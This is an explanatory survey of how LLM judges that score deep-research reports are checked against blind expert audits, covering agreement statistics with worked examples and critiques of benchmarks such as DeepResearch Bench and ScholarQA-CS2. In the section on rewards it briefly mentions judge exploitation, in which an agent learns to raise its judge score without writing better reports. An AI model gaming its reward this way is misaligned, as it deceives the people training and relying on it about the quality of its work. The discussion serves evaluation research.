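# How well automated judges of AI research reports agree with expert human audits

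## What is compared when a judge is checked against experts?

A deep-research agent is an AI system that takes an open question, searches many sources in several steps and writes a long report with citations. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity offer one, and people use them for market analyses, policy briefs or surveys of a scientific literature. *Deep Research* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop in which the agent breaks the question into smaller queries, collects and filters material, keeps a memory of what it has found, and writes an answer with sources. It searches again when it finds a gap. Ordinary retrieval-augmented generation is simpler because a program looks up passages in a fixed collection and a language model answers from them.

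The finished report may run to dozens of pages and has no answer key. A program can check a multiple-choice answer or run a piece of code, but two good reports on the same question may differ in structure, emphasis and most of their sources. In *DeepResearch Bench*, the typical benchmark in this field, Du, Xu and colleagues (2025) consider it almost impossible to establish a standard answer to a complex research question. So somebody has to read the report and judge it, preferably somebody who knows the subject.

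An expert audit is a controlled, blind assessment, so the experts do not know which agent wrote which report. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) ran a small one. It drew ten pairs of machine-written research reports, hid the methods behind them, randomised the order of presentation and gave each pair to five participants, who applied the same criteria as an automated judge.

Audits take a lot of expert time. In Du and colleagues' study, three experts read four reports on each of 50 questions, each spending about an hour and a half per question, for a total of 225 hours. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026), experts were paid about $31 an hour and took 45 to 50 minutes to compare three reports, or 90 minutes when they also graded relevance, coverage and citations separately. Grading a single investment research report takes even longer, at tens of hours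 per annotator according to *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026).

A judge is a language model that does the same marking as the experts. It receives the question, the report and a set of instructions, and returns a score or a preference. Du and colleagues' judge cost about 13 cents per query. Training an agent needs far more marks than a benchmark does. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) used roughly 9,000 training questions and had its agent write several reports on each, too many for any panel of experts to read. At that volume even machine marking becomes expensive. The *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) trained a smaller judge to stay within budget, because it expected that marking a full rubric with a large model would take dozens of calls per report.

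The judge is a cheap substitute for the experts. To test how good a substitute it is, researchers collect verdicts from the judge and the experts on the same reports and compare them. The result depends on the form of the verdicts and on the measure of agreement, and the choice of measure can make a mediocre judge look excellent.

### Forms of judging

The simplest method is to show the judge one report and ask for a score, say from 1 to 10. In preliminary experiments, Du and colleagues found that judges used this way tend to give uniformly high scores, so good and mediocre reports score much the same.

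Asking the judge to read two reports on the same question and pick the better one avoids part of that problem. Hwang and colleagues note that people, too, find comparison easier than absolute scoring, because they don't have to agree on what a 7 means and can notice differences too fine for a coarse scale. But comparing every pair of ten agents takes 45 comparisons per question, and judges may favour whichever report comes first, or the longer one. The usual remedy for the order effect is to run each comparison twice with the reports swapped. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, did this for 4,000 pairs of chatbot answers and recorded a tie whenever the two runs picked different winners. Their five judges gave consistent verdicts in both orders on 79% to 89% of the pairs.

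A rubric replaces the general question "how good is this?" with a list of narrower ones. Each criterion might name a fact that the report should contain, a comparison it should draw, or an error it should avoid, and each carries a weight. Shao and colleagues compute the score of a report $y$ on a question $x$ as

$$S(x,y)=\frac{\sum_k w_k\,J(r_k,y)}{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k}$$

where $r_k$ is a criterion, $w_k$ its weight, and $J$ the judge's mark of 0, 0.5 or 1. Take three desirable features with weights 3, 2 and 1, and one error with weight −2. A report that fully has the first feature, half has the second and lacks the third earns 3 + 1 + 0 = 4 points out of 6, or 0.67. If it also commits the error, it drops to 2 out of 6, or 0.33.

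*Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a simpler scheme, in which the judge marks every criterion 0 or 1 and the score is the plain average. The Step-DeepResearch developers started with three grades but found that judges and human experts agreed less often on the middle one, "partially satisfied", so the developers merged it with "not satisfied" for desirable features.

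When a judge scores reports against a rubric, whoever wrote the rubric has already made part of the judgement by choosing the criteria. The judge can agree with experts on every criterion and still give a total score that misses something the experts value, because the rubric leaves it out. Evidence that a judge agrees with experts on the criteria therefore does not establish that it agrees with them on which report is better.

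The remaining form puts a reference report beside the one under assessment. Du and colleagues' judge scores both on the same weighted criteria, and the final score is the target's share of the total:

$$S_{\text{final}}=\frac{S_{\text{target}}}{S_{\text{target}}+S_{\text{reference}}}$$

A report as good as the reference gets 0.5, and one that earns 6 points against the reference's 8 gets 0.43. This scoring method clusters scores near the middle, so a gap of a few hundredths can reflect a real difference in quality. The scores also depend on the reference, which here was written by a Google deep-research agent.

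### From a score to a reward

In reinforcement learning, the judge's score is the reward that training increases. The agent writes several reports on the same question, the judge scores each, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make the higher-scoring reports more likely. Both Shao and colleagues and *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each report with the others in its group. In the standard version, a report with reward $R_i$ receives the advantage $A_i=(R_i-\bar R)/s_R$, where $\bar R$ is the group's average and $s_R$ its standard deviation. If four reports score 0.4, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6, the advantages are about −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4, so training makes the last report more likely and the first less likely. Adding 0.1 to every score would not change the advantages. DEEPRUBRIC adds smaller rewards for format, citation quality and use of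 search tools, but gives the rubric score the largest weight. A reward needs no judge when a program can check the answer. *Autorubric* (2026) notes that rewards from a rubric are interpretable, but no program can verify them with certainty. They are cheap, at least for short answers, where the judging in Autorubric's demonstration cost about 12 dollars for 50 training steps. A judge used to provide rewards is a training judge, and the agent may learn to raise its score without writing better reports, which is judge exploitation.

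### Measures for scores and rankings

Suppose three agents, A, B and C, each answer four questions, and a panel of experts and a judge both score all twelve reports out of 10.

| Question | Experts' scores for A, B, C | Judge's scores for A, B, C | Pairs on which they match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8, 6, 4 | 8, 7, 5 | 3 of 3 |
| 2 | 6, 7, 5 | 8, 6, 5 | 2 of 3 |
| 3 | 9, 5, 6 | 8, 7, 5 | 2 of 3 |
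| 4 | 7, 8, 3 | 9, 6, 5 | 2 of 3 |
| Average or total | 7.5, 6.5, 4.5 | 8.25, 6.5, 5.0 | 9 of 12 |

Pairwise agreement is the most direct measure. For every pair of reports on the same question, one checks whether the judge prefers the report that the experts prefer:

$$P=\frac{\text{pairs on which judge and experts prefer the same report}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

On question 2, the experts rank B above A but the judge ranks A above B, so that pair counts as a miss. Over all four questions, the judge matches the experts on 9 of 12 pairs, or 75%. Choosing at random would match 50% on average if there are no ties.

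Agreement percentages from two studies are comparable only if the studies treat ties the same way. Hwang and colleagues let their experts declare a tie, and recorded a disagreement when only one of the two experts did so. Agreement between experts was 55.0% under that rule, but the same judgements gave 82.9% under a more lenient one.

Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. With $e_i$ for the experts' scores, $j_i$ for the judge's and bars for averages,

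$$r=\frac{\sum_i (e_i-\bar e)(j_i-\bar j)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (e_i-\bar e)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (j_i-\bar j)^2}}$$

The correlation between a judge's scores and the experts' scores runs from −1 to 1. A judge that scored every report exactly two points higher than the experts did would still have a correlation of 1. It would rank the reports in the same order as the experts, but it could pass a report that they would fail.

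Spearman correlation is Pearson correlation applied to ranks. Without ties it reduces to

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between an item's two ranks and $n$ the number of items. Kendall correlation counts pairs instead. If $C$ pairs stand in the same order in both rankings and $D$ in opposite orders, then

$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

When there are no ties, Kendall's τ is pairwise agreement $P$ on another scale, with $\tau=2P-1$. Agreement of 75% is therefore the same result as a τ of 0.5, though it sounds better. A variant, τ-b, corrects for ties.

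The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is sensitive to the scores themselves as well as to their order. Du and colleagues use the version

$$\text{ICC}(1,1)=\frac{MS_B-MS_W}{MS_B+(k-1)\,MS_W}$$

for $k$ raters per report. $MS_B$, the mean square between reports, measures how much the average scores differ from one report to the next, and $MS_W$, the mean square within reports, how much the raters differ over the same report. The coefficient approaches 1 when raters give nearly identical scores. It turns negative when they differ more over a single report than the reports differ from one another. Treating the judge and the panel as two raters of the twelve reports above gives an ICC of about 0.59. Du and colleagues apply the measure to the experts alone and leave out questions with a negative value before they compute correlations for single questions. That removes noise, but it also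 removes the questions on which experts found quality hardest to agree about.

### Single reports and whole systems

Each of these measures can apply at two levels. Report-level agreement compares the judge with the experts on individual reports, or on pairs of reports about the same question. System-level agreement compares them on agents' average scores over many questions. In the example, the experts' averages are 7.5, 6.5 and 4.5, and the judge's are 8.25, 6.5 and 5.0. Here are the same scores at both levels, with the report-level correlations calculated for each question and then averaged.

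| Measure | Agents' averages | Individual reports |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise agreement | 3 of 3 | 9 of 12 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.97 | 0.61 |
| Spearman correlation | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| Kendall correlation | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Benchmark developers could truthfully report that this judge correlates with experts at 0.97, even though it agrees with them on two of the four questions when comparing A and B, the closest pair. The judge ranks A first on every question, while the experts preferred B's report on questions 2 and 4.

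In the table, the judge ranks agent A above B and B above C on all four questions. A program that ignored the reports' content, recognised each agent by its house style and always applied this order would match the experts on the same 9 pairs and produce the same ranking of agents. We therefore can't tell from these data whether the judge evaluated the reports well or ranked the agents by reputation.

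Averaging explains the gap. If the judge's errors on single reports are independent, they partly cancel, and the error in an agent's average shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so over 50 questions it is about a seventh as large as on one. System-level agreement can therefore be high even when the judge makes large random errors on single reports. A steady bias towards one agent's style does not shrink with averaging, so it can upset the ranking however many questions the benchmark has.

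Han and Kim tested how far this averaging helps in practice. Their judges compared pairs of answers from nine chatbots, and the human reference was a single user's vote on each pair, not an expert audit. Agreement on single verdicts was low for every judge, with a median Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.22. The judges' rankings of the nine chatbots varied widely in how well they matched the human ranking, with Kendall's τ from 0.17 to 0.89. Of the 36 possible pairs of chatbots, each of the best two judges put 2 in the wrong order and the worst put 15. The median τ was 0.67, although Han and Kim had predicted above 0.8 before collecting the verdicts, based on the common view that judges can rank systems correctly even when they misjudge individual items.

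A correlation of 0.97 across only three agents is weak evidence, because a judge that ordered them at random would get the whole order right one time in six. A high correlation across a long leaderboard can come mainly from separating strong systems from weak ones, which is easy. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) reports that, in research on search engines, Clarke and Dietz showed that judges based on language models did not reliably identify the best systems even where the overall rankings correlated well.

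Small samples are also a problem at the report level. *DEER* (2025) had two experts score three reports on each of 15 tasks, computed correlations within each task, and then averaged them. With three reports and no ties, Spearman's ρ can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1, so swapping two neighbouring reports in an otherwise perfect ranking lowers that task's ρ from 1 to 0.5.

Someone choosing between two products needs system-level agreement, while someone deciding whether to rely on a particular report needs report-level agreement. Training also needs report-level agreement, but specifically among reports from the same agent, because all the reports in a training group come from one agent and the judge must distinguish the better ones from the worse. A correlation between the averages of different agents carries almost no information about this ability. The usual report-level figure is only a partial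 guide to it, because it comes from pairs of reports written by different agents.

### Measures for labels

Rubric marks are labels such as "satisfied" or "not satisfied", and the obvious measure is the share of labels on which judge and expert agree. If most criteria are satisfied, however, two raters will agree often by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each rater assigned labels at random but in the same overall proportions.

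Suppose a judge and an expert each mark 80% of criteria "satisfied" and agree on 85% of them. By chance, they would both say "satisfied" on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of criteria and both say "not satisfied" on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so the chance agreement $p_e$ is 0.68. Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.53, which means their agreement is roughly halfway between chance and perfect. A judge that marked everything "satisfied" would agree with this expert 80% of the time but have a kappa of 0.

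Real studies show gaps of this size. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 medical studies and describes one in which the judge and humans agreed on 80% of items with a kappa of 0.59. Kappa can also reveal disagreement that correlation misses. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 judges on both measures. Of these, 36 reached a correlation of at least 0.80 with human scores, but only 27 of those also resembled human annotators on kappa.

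For graded labels, such as a score from 1 to 5, plain kappa treats a one-point disagreement the same as a four-point one. Weighted kappa, which *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) uses, counts large disagreements more than small ones.

Krippendorff's alpha rests on the same idea, stated in terms of disagreement:

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) gives the full calculation for scores from 1 to 5, including a function that sets how much each difference counts. *Rating Roulette* (2025) prefers alpha because it works with any number of raters, missing data and different kinds of scale. Audits often need that flexibility because few experts mark every report. With two raters and a few hundred yes-or-no marks, the choice of statistic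 makes little difference, and alpha is also about 0.53 in the example above.

Macro-F1 treats the judge as a classifier and the experts' labels as the truth. For each label $c$, out of $m$ labels in all, one counts the true positives $TP_c$, where both gave that label, the false positives $FP_c$, where only the judge did, and the false negatives $FN_c$, where only the experts did:

$$F1_c=\frac{2\,TP_c}{2\,TP_c+FP_c+FN_c},\qquad \text{macro-}F1=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{c} F1_c$$

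Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two labels' F1 scores, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. If the example above has 200 criteria, both raters call 145 satisfied and 25 unsatisfied, and they disagree on the other 30, with 15 in each direction. F1 is 0.91 for "satisfied" and 0.63 for "not satisfied", so macro-F1 is 0.77. A judge that called every criterion satisfied would get 0.44.

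A known drawback of chance correction is that kappa can be low when one label dominates, even if the raters nearly always agree. For example, if two raters each mark 95% of 200 criteria "satisfied" and agree on 92% of the criteria, kappa is only 0.16. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa for this reason and reports raw agreement with two coefficients that are less sensitive to imbalanced labels, PABAK and Gwet's AC1. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports kappa and alpha alongside raw agreement.

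In that example, though, the expert finds 10 criteria unsatisfied and the judge catches 2 of them, so the low value may not be just an artefact. If the rubric is meant to find a report's failures, 0.16 is a fairer description of the judge than 92%.

### How often experts agree with one another

Whether 75% agreement between a judge and experts is good depends on how often the experts agree with each other, and they disagree a lot about research reports. The judge's agreement with experts is therefore usually compared with the agreement between experts. For example, *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* reports the judge's kappa alongside the kappas for all ten pairs of its five human annotators.

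In the blind audit in *The Alien Space of Science*, the judge's verdict matched 68% of the 50 individual judgements, while two participants who had read the same pair agreed only 58% of the time. This pattern recurs in the literature. It doesn't by itself show that the judge is better than the experts, because a judge can match experts more often than they match each other without detecting anything in a report that they miss. Suppose each expert independently sides with the common view of their field 70% of the time. Two experts will then agree on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of pairs, but a judge that always gives the common view will match any one of them 70% of the time. The difference arises because comparing two experts includes the individual taste and carelessness of both, while comparing an expert with a steady judge includes only that of one. The audit was also small, with ten pairs, and the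 95% interval for the judge's figure ran from 54% to 80%, which includes the experts' 58%.

The result also depends on which human verdict serves as the reference. Li and colleagues mention a judge that agreed with at least one expert in 83% of cases but with the majority of experts in only 51%. Many studies compare the judge with an average of experts' scores. Du and colleagues average three experts, and DEER averages two. An average is steadier than a single expert's score, so a study favors the judge if it compares the judge's agreement with the average to the agreement between two individual experts.

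## How do benchmarks validate their judges, and what do they report?

Benchmark developers usually test their judge once, on a sample of reports that people have also assessed, and then publish the agreement rate. Published rates range from about 70% to 98%, and much of that spread comes from differences in how the tests were designed. This section starts with DeepResearch Bench because Du and colleagues gave enough detail for readers to check their figures.

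### How RACE scores a report

DeepResearch Bench has 100 questions across 22 fields, half in Chinese and half in English. People with a doctorate or more than five years' experience in the field wrote them. A single judge model carries out every step of the scoring method, RACE (Reference-based Adaptive Criteria-driven Evaluation framework with Dynamic Weighting).

The judge starts from the question alone. It decides how much weight to give each of four dimensions: comprehensiveness, depth, instruction-following and readability. A language model may choose slightly different weights each time, so it repeats this step $T$ times and RACE takes the average for each dimension $d$:

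$$W_d=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} w_d^{(j)}$$

For each dimension, the judge then writes criteria suited to the question, with weights $w_{d,k}$ that add up to 1. If the question asks for a market forecast, the judge might write a depth criterion about the assumptions behind the forecast.

Only then does the judge read any reports. It receives the target and the reference together, with the full list of criteria, and scores both on each one. A program has already cleaned up the citations, because long or complicated ones can disturb the scoring. If $s_{R,d,k}$ is the score of report $R$ on criterion $k$ of dimension $d$, the report's weighted total is

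$$S_{\text{int}}(R)=\sum_d W_d\sum_k w_{d,k}\,s_{R,d,k}$$

and the final score is the target's share of the two totals, multiplied by 100 on the leaderboard. Suppose the judge weights the dimensions at 0.30, 0.35, 0.20 and 0.15. The target earns 7, 6, 8 and 8 on them and the reference earns 8 on each. The totals are 7.0 and 8.0, so the target scores 7/15, or 46.7.

RACE does not check whether the cited sources support the report. A separate procedure, FACT, extracts each cited statement, fetches the cited web page and uses a smaller model to judge whether the page supports it. In a sample of 100 statements, the model's verdicts matched people's for 96% of the statements people considered supported and 92% of those they considered unsupported. The figures below all concern RACE.

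### The validation experiment

Du and colleagues tested RACE by comparing its scores with those of human experts. The test covered the benchmark's 50 Chinese questions but not the 50 English ones. For each question, three experts read four reports, each from a different agent, and scored them overall and on the four dimensions, with only basic instructions. More than 70 annotators with master's degrees and relevant expertise did the scoring, and none handled more than three questions.

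Du and colleagues also ran altered versions of RACE on the same reports to see which parts mattered. For the plain prompt in the table, they simply asked the judge for a score.

| Version | Pairwise agreement | Pearson correlation, agents' averages | Spearman correlation, within questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RACE | 71.3% | 0.995 | 0.59 |
| No weights | 71.1% | 0.997 | 0.58 |
| Target and reference in reverse order | 69.6% | 0.972 | 0.55 |
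| Same criteria for every question | 68.3% | 0.987 | 0.58 |
| No reference report | 66.6% | 0.975 | 0.51 |
| Plain prompt | 58.9% | 0.989 | 0.44 |
| Experts with one another | 68.4% | | |

Full RACE scores 12 points higher in pairwise agreement than the plain prompt. The reference report accounts for nearly 5 of those points, the tailored criteria for 3, and the weights for only 0.2. Reversing the order of the two reports lowers agreement by 1.8 points, so the judge's verdict depends a little on their order.

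### Does RACE agree with experts more than they agree with each other?

Du and colleagues point out that RACE's 71.3% is above the 68.4% agreement among the experts. According to their appendix, the human preference that RACE had to match for each pair comes from the average of the three experts' scores. The appendix does not define the agreement among experts, which is presumably between individuals. If so, the comparison favors RACE, because an average is steadier than one expert's scores.

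The calculation may have been different, judging by the published percentages. Four reports make six pairs, so 50 questions give 300 pairs, and every rate should be a whole number out of 300. But the plain prompt's 58.89% and the experts' 68.44% are 530 and 616 out of 900, which are not whole numbers out of 300. All the other published rates are whole numbers out of 900 too. Comparing the judge with each of three experts separately would give 900 comparisons, and so would comparing the experts two at a time. If the rates were calculated that way, the two figures are directly comparable. But three runs of the judge against the averaged scores would also give 900 comparisons.

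Whether RACE does better than an ordinary expert depends on this detail. Assume again that each expert independently agrees with the common view of the field at some fixed rate. Agreement of 68.4% between two experts implies a rate of about 80%. A fourth expert of the same kind would then match the majority of the three on about 74% of pairs. So if 71.3% is RACE's agreement with the panel, RACE does slightly worse than an ordinary expert would. If it is RACE's agreement with single experts, RACE matches the common view about 85% of the time, compared with about 80% for an ordinary expert.

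Ties could also bias the comparison in the judge's favor. An expert can give two reports the same score, but RACE scores each report by a ratio of weighted totals, which is almost never equal for two reports. Suppose each expert ties 10% of pairs, independently of the others, and a tie counts as a separate verdict, as the appendix implies. A judge that never ties can then match an expert on up to 90% of pairs, while two experts can match each other on at most 82%, because exactly one of them ties on the other 18%. Ties alone could therefore produce a gap of three points.

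The sample is also fairly small. Even if the 300 pairs were independent, the 95% interval around 71.3% would run from about 66% to 76%, which includes the experts' figure but not the plain prompt's. RACE probably agrees with experts about as often as they agree with one another, and it clearly agrees with them more often than a plain prompt does.

### The correlations

The correlation of 0.995 is calculated from four points, one average per agent. The plain prompt reached 0.989 while getting about four pairs in ten wrong, so this measure barely distinguishes good judges from poor ones. One likely reason is that the agents fell into two well-separated groups. On the full benchmark, the agents from Google and OpenAI scored 48.9 and 47.0, and those from Perplexity and xAI scored 42.3 and 40.2. If experts had ranked the top two in the opposite order, with the same gaps between scores, the correlation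 would still have been 0.93.

The correlations within questions are much lower, even though Du and colleagues dropped the 13 of 50 questions that had a negative intraclass correlation. On the other 37, RACE's average Spearman correlation with the experts was 0.59. With four reports, a judge gets 0.6 if it separates the best two from the worst two but reverses the order within each pair. The average over all 50 questions would probably be lower.

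### Gemini's three roles, and the judge in use now

Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the reports in the original benchmark. A Google agent built on it wrote the reference reports, and the same agent came first on the leaderboard. If a model gives higher scores to reports that resemble its own, both the judge and the references could have helped that agent win.

Du and colleagues tried three other judges on the same expert data. OpenAI's o4-mini reached 70.9% pairwise agreement and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet 70.8%, so RACE can agree with experts without a Gemini judge. OpenAI's o3 reached 68.1%, so Du and colleagues could not have reported that the judge beat the experts if they had chosen o3.

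The benchmark has changed its judge since then. In February, *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) used GPT-4.1, citing the benchmark's official guidelines. By May, *Planner-Centric Reinforcement Learning for Deep Research with Structure-Aware Reward* (2026) ran the official judge with GPT-5.5. The official leaderboard of 14 September also used GPT-5.5, according to the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026). On that leaderboard, the 2025 Google agent scores 50.0 and the OpenAI agent 47.8. Google's lead is slightly wider under an OpenAI judge than it was under Gemini, so bias in the original judge does not seem to explain it. The reference reports are harder to rule out as a source of bias, because any judge that uses them compares other reports with what a Gemini agent covered.

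The 71.3% figure is for the 2025 judge, and a newer model may agree with experts more or less often. *LIFESEARCH* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on yes-or-no criteria that experts had also marked. GPT-5.5 at its best setting matched the experts on 79.4% of the criteria, and Gemini 3.1 Pro matched them on 84.3%. The task differs from RACE, but the gap shows that the choice of judge still matters among recent models.

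The reports have changed as well. All four dedicated agents that Du and colleagues ranked in 2025 averaged below 50, meaning their reports were judged weaker than the references. In the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report*, newer agents from OpenAI and Anthropic score 55.0 and 53.4. The judge now has to rank reports that it scores above the reference, with gaps of a point or two between the leaders, and the 2025 experiment gives little evidence of how well it can do this.

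### What other studies report

The judge's task in later benchmarks differs from its task in DeepResearch Bench. *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of a subject a report covers. It builds a tree of linked Wikipedia topics and turns each link into a criterion, for a total of 44,102 criteria across 144 questions. LifeSearch (Wang and colleagues) has 203 questions from everyday life and office work, each with about 20 expert-written criteria. *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) scores reports individually on some criteria and compares them in pairs on others.

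| Study | Who rated | What they rated | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Three annotators with relevant expertise per question | 200 reports, 50 questions | Pairwise agreement | 71.3% |
| Huang and colleagues, whole reports | Three experts | 72 reports, 12 questions | Kendall correlation within questions | 0.70 to 0.75 |
| Huang and colleagues, criteria | Human reviewers | 3,695 marks on 12 reports | Macro-F1 | 0.89 |
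| Wang and colleagues, criteria | Two or three domain experts per report | 402 criteria on 20 reports | Share of marks that match | 84.3% |
| Wang and colleagues, rankings | Annotators | 210 reports, 30 questions | Spearman correlation over seven agents | 0.89 |
| Wu and colleagues | Blinded human raters | 80 pairs of reports, 40 questions | Agreement, with ties as a third verdict | 86.3% |

### Why the results differ so much

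Agreement between judges and people depends partly on the criterion. *LiveResearchBench* (2025) has 100 expert-curated tasks and uses different procedures for different aspects of a report, such as counting inconsistencies to assess logical consistency and comparing the report with a reference to assess depth. Its judge, which combines Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, had 98.3% agreement with people on presentation and organisation but 82.0% on factual and logical consistency. The gap is unsurprising, since it is easier to check whether a report has clear headings than to find two contradictory numbers ten pages apart. An average over both criteria would depend mostly on how many easy criteria the rubric contained.

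Measured agreement also depends on the number of possible labels. In DRBench Pro, the judge can mark a criterion satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. With all three labels, macro-F1 against the human-reviewed labels was 0.81 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.63 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Huang and colleagues then merged "partially satisfied" with "not satisfied" and, from the same marks by each judge, got 0.89 and 0.87. Merging removed the distinction on which people and judges most often differed, so the merged labels no longer show whether a report partially satisfied a criterion or didn't satisfy it at all.

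Good marks on criteria do not guarantee a good score for the whole report. Huang and colleagues showed this by keeping the judge's marks fixed and changing only the formula that combined them. When they used the plain share of satisfied criteria, the average Spearman correlation with experts' overall ratings was 0.60. Their final formula computes breadth $B$ and depth $D$ separately and combines them as

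$$S=\sqrt{B\,D}$$

Breadth gives equal weight to each main branch of the subject. Depth rewards a report for following a chain of related topics, and gives less credit for a distant topic if the report skips the links leading to it. With this formula the correlation rose to 0.83. The final formula was the best of those compared on these 72 reports, so its advantage might be somewhat smaller on new ones.

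If there were no ties, DRBench Pro's Kendall correlations of 0.70 to 0.75 would correspond to pairwise agreement of about 85% to 88%, well above RACE's 71%. But by design, the experts in DRBench Pro rated breadth and depth, the qualities its formula measures, while those in DeepResearch Bench also had to weigh readability and how well the report followed the instructions. The two studies also used different agents, and a wider spread of quality makes any judge look better.

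Wu and colleagues sampled pairs with small, medium and large gaps between the reports' machine scores. People and judges tend to agree about large gaps, so the 86.3% depends partly on how many such pairs the sample contains. Its margin of error is also wide, from about 77% to 92% if the 80 pairs are independent. In a second test, they compared reports with deliberately revised versions, after people had confirmed how each revision changed the quality. The macro-F1 was only 64.2%, the highest of the methods they tried. The second test is closer to judging reports during training, because those an agent writes on the same question also tend to resemble one another.

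LifeSearch's correlation of 0.89 measures how closely its judge's ranking of seven agents matches the human ranking. People ranked 210 reports, and Wang and colleagues combined those rankings into one order of the agents. The human and judge orders agree on the top four agents and differ on 2 of the 21 pairs. The judge's own order changes when more questions are included. On the 30 questions in the study, it ranks Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro above Kimi-K3, and Hy3 above Claude Opus 4.8, but across all 203 questions it reverses both pairs.

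Benchmarks also choose whether to compare the judge with individual experts or with the group's verdict. In the audit in *The Alien Space of Science*, the judge's verdicts matched 68% of individual judgements but 8 of the 10 majority verdicts. In LifeSearch, the experts first marked 402 criteria independently, then discussed the 65 on which they disagreed and settled on a label for each. The judge agreed with 84.3% of the final labels. Since the experts were unanimous on 84% of the criteria before any discussion, any two of them must have agreed at least that often on average. The judge was therefore no more reliable than an individual expert, even though the group's labels are easier to match.

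Developers also tend to choose a judge using the same data they validate it on. Wang and colleagues tried 11 settings of four models on the 402 criteria, picked the best one and reported its accuracy on those criteria. Choosing the highest of 11 scores tends to overstate accuracy, though probably not by much here, because the top three were all settings of Gemini 3.1 Pro and lay within 0.75 points of each other. Du and colleagues likewise picked Gemini 2.5 Pro for its results on the 50 validation questions. DeepResearch-ReportEval, another benchmark, went further and tuned its judge's prompts on the same reports it used for validation. A prompt can fit the quirks of a few raters, so agreement measured this way is likely to be too high. Testing the final prompt on reports not used for tuning would avoid this problem.

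Even if a judge marks every criterion correctly, its scores can favour an agent when the criteria are biased. Huang and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 to write the questions and criteria for DRBench Pro, and Claude Opus 5 came first. To check for bias, they rebuilt the benchmark with a Chinese model, Kimi K2.6, and compared four agents on 10 questions. Claude Opus 5 still had the highest average, but its lead over Grok 4.5 fell from 5.6 points to 2.6. Ten questions are too few to measure the effect precisely. None of the agreement figures on criteria would have revealed such a bias, because they only show whether the judge applied the criteria as people would.

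Finally, the raters differ in expertise. Du and colleagues required a master's degree and knowledge of the field. In LifeSearch, domain experts marked the individual criteria, but Wang and colleagues describe the people who ranked whole reports only as annotators. These annotators considered factual accuracy, completeness and formatting. A careful non-specialist can judge formatting and notice many omissions, but may accept a plausible claim that a specialist would know is false. If the automated judge accepts the claim too, that counts as agreement.

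## Does the agreement hold for single reports and for real specialists?

Most developers publish one agreement rate for their judge, measured against people who seldom specialise in the exact question a report answers. Hwang and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, compared the same judge with experts on single reports and on whole agents, and then varied how well the experts knew the subject.

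### The ScholarQA-CS2 study

ScholarQA-CS2 is a benchmark of 200 computer-science questions. Its judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, computes four metrics and averages them. Answer recall is the share of rubric points that the report covers, and answer relevance is the share of the report's paragraphs that directly address the question. Citation precision is the share of citations that support their claims, and citation recall is the share of claims that their citations fully support. Another model creates the rubrics by extracting candidate points from a pool of reports and merging them. When experts ranked these pooled rubrics against alternatives, they preferred them in 70% of the comparisons involving them, but preferred human-written rubrics in only 28% of theirs.

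Five experts, four with doctorates and one with a master's degree, judged reports from six agents. These were the institute's ScholarQA, Storm, the agents of Elicit, OpenAI and Perplexity, and a small model fine-tuned on questions and answers from the institute's live service. An expert read three reports on the same question and gave them gold, silver and bronze medals, with ties allowed. Each ranking therefore yields three pairs of reports to compare.

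In the main setting, the experts received questions at random. Two experts ranked the reports on each of the 200 questions, which gave 600 pairs, each judged twice. The reading took roughly 300 hours. In the near-expert setting, four of the experts chose benchmark questions in or near their own field and rated the reports on the four metrics before ranking them, which gave 60 pairs from 20 questions. In the specialist setting, all five experts wrote new questions on topics they knew in depth, ideally from their own research. They then rated and ranked the reports in the same way, which gave 75 pairs from 25 questions.

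The main setting gave these results for the judge:

| Measure | All pairs | Pairs on which the experts agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Kendall τ-b over six agents | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Kendall τ-b over agents, without Elicit | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Kendall τ-b on single reports | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Pairwise agreement | 51.6% | 62.4% |

The experts agreed with one another on 55.0% of pairs. Hwang and colleagues conclude that overall preferences are a fair way to check a judge's ranking of agents but a poor way to check its verdicts on single reports.

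Even the ranking of agents is unreliable. In the final ranking, the judge orders 4 of the 15 pairs of agents differently from the experts, and 3 of those pairs involve Elicit, which the judge places second and the experts place fifth. Hwang and colleagues had converted every report to a common format so that the experts could not recognise its maker. Such blinding is necessary in an expert audit, but they suspect that the conversion damaged Elicit's reports in particular.

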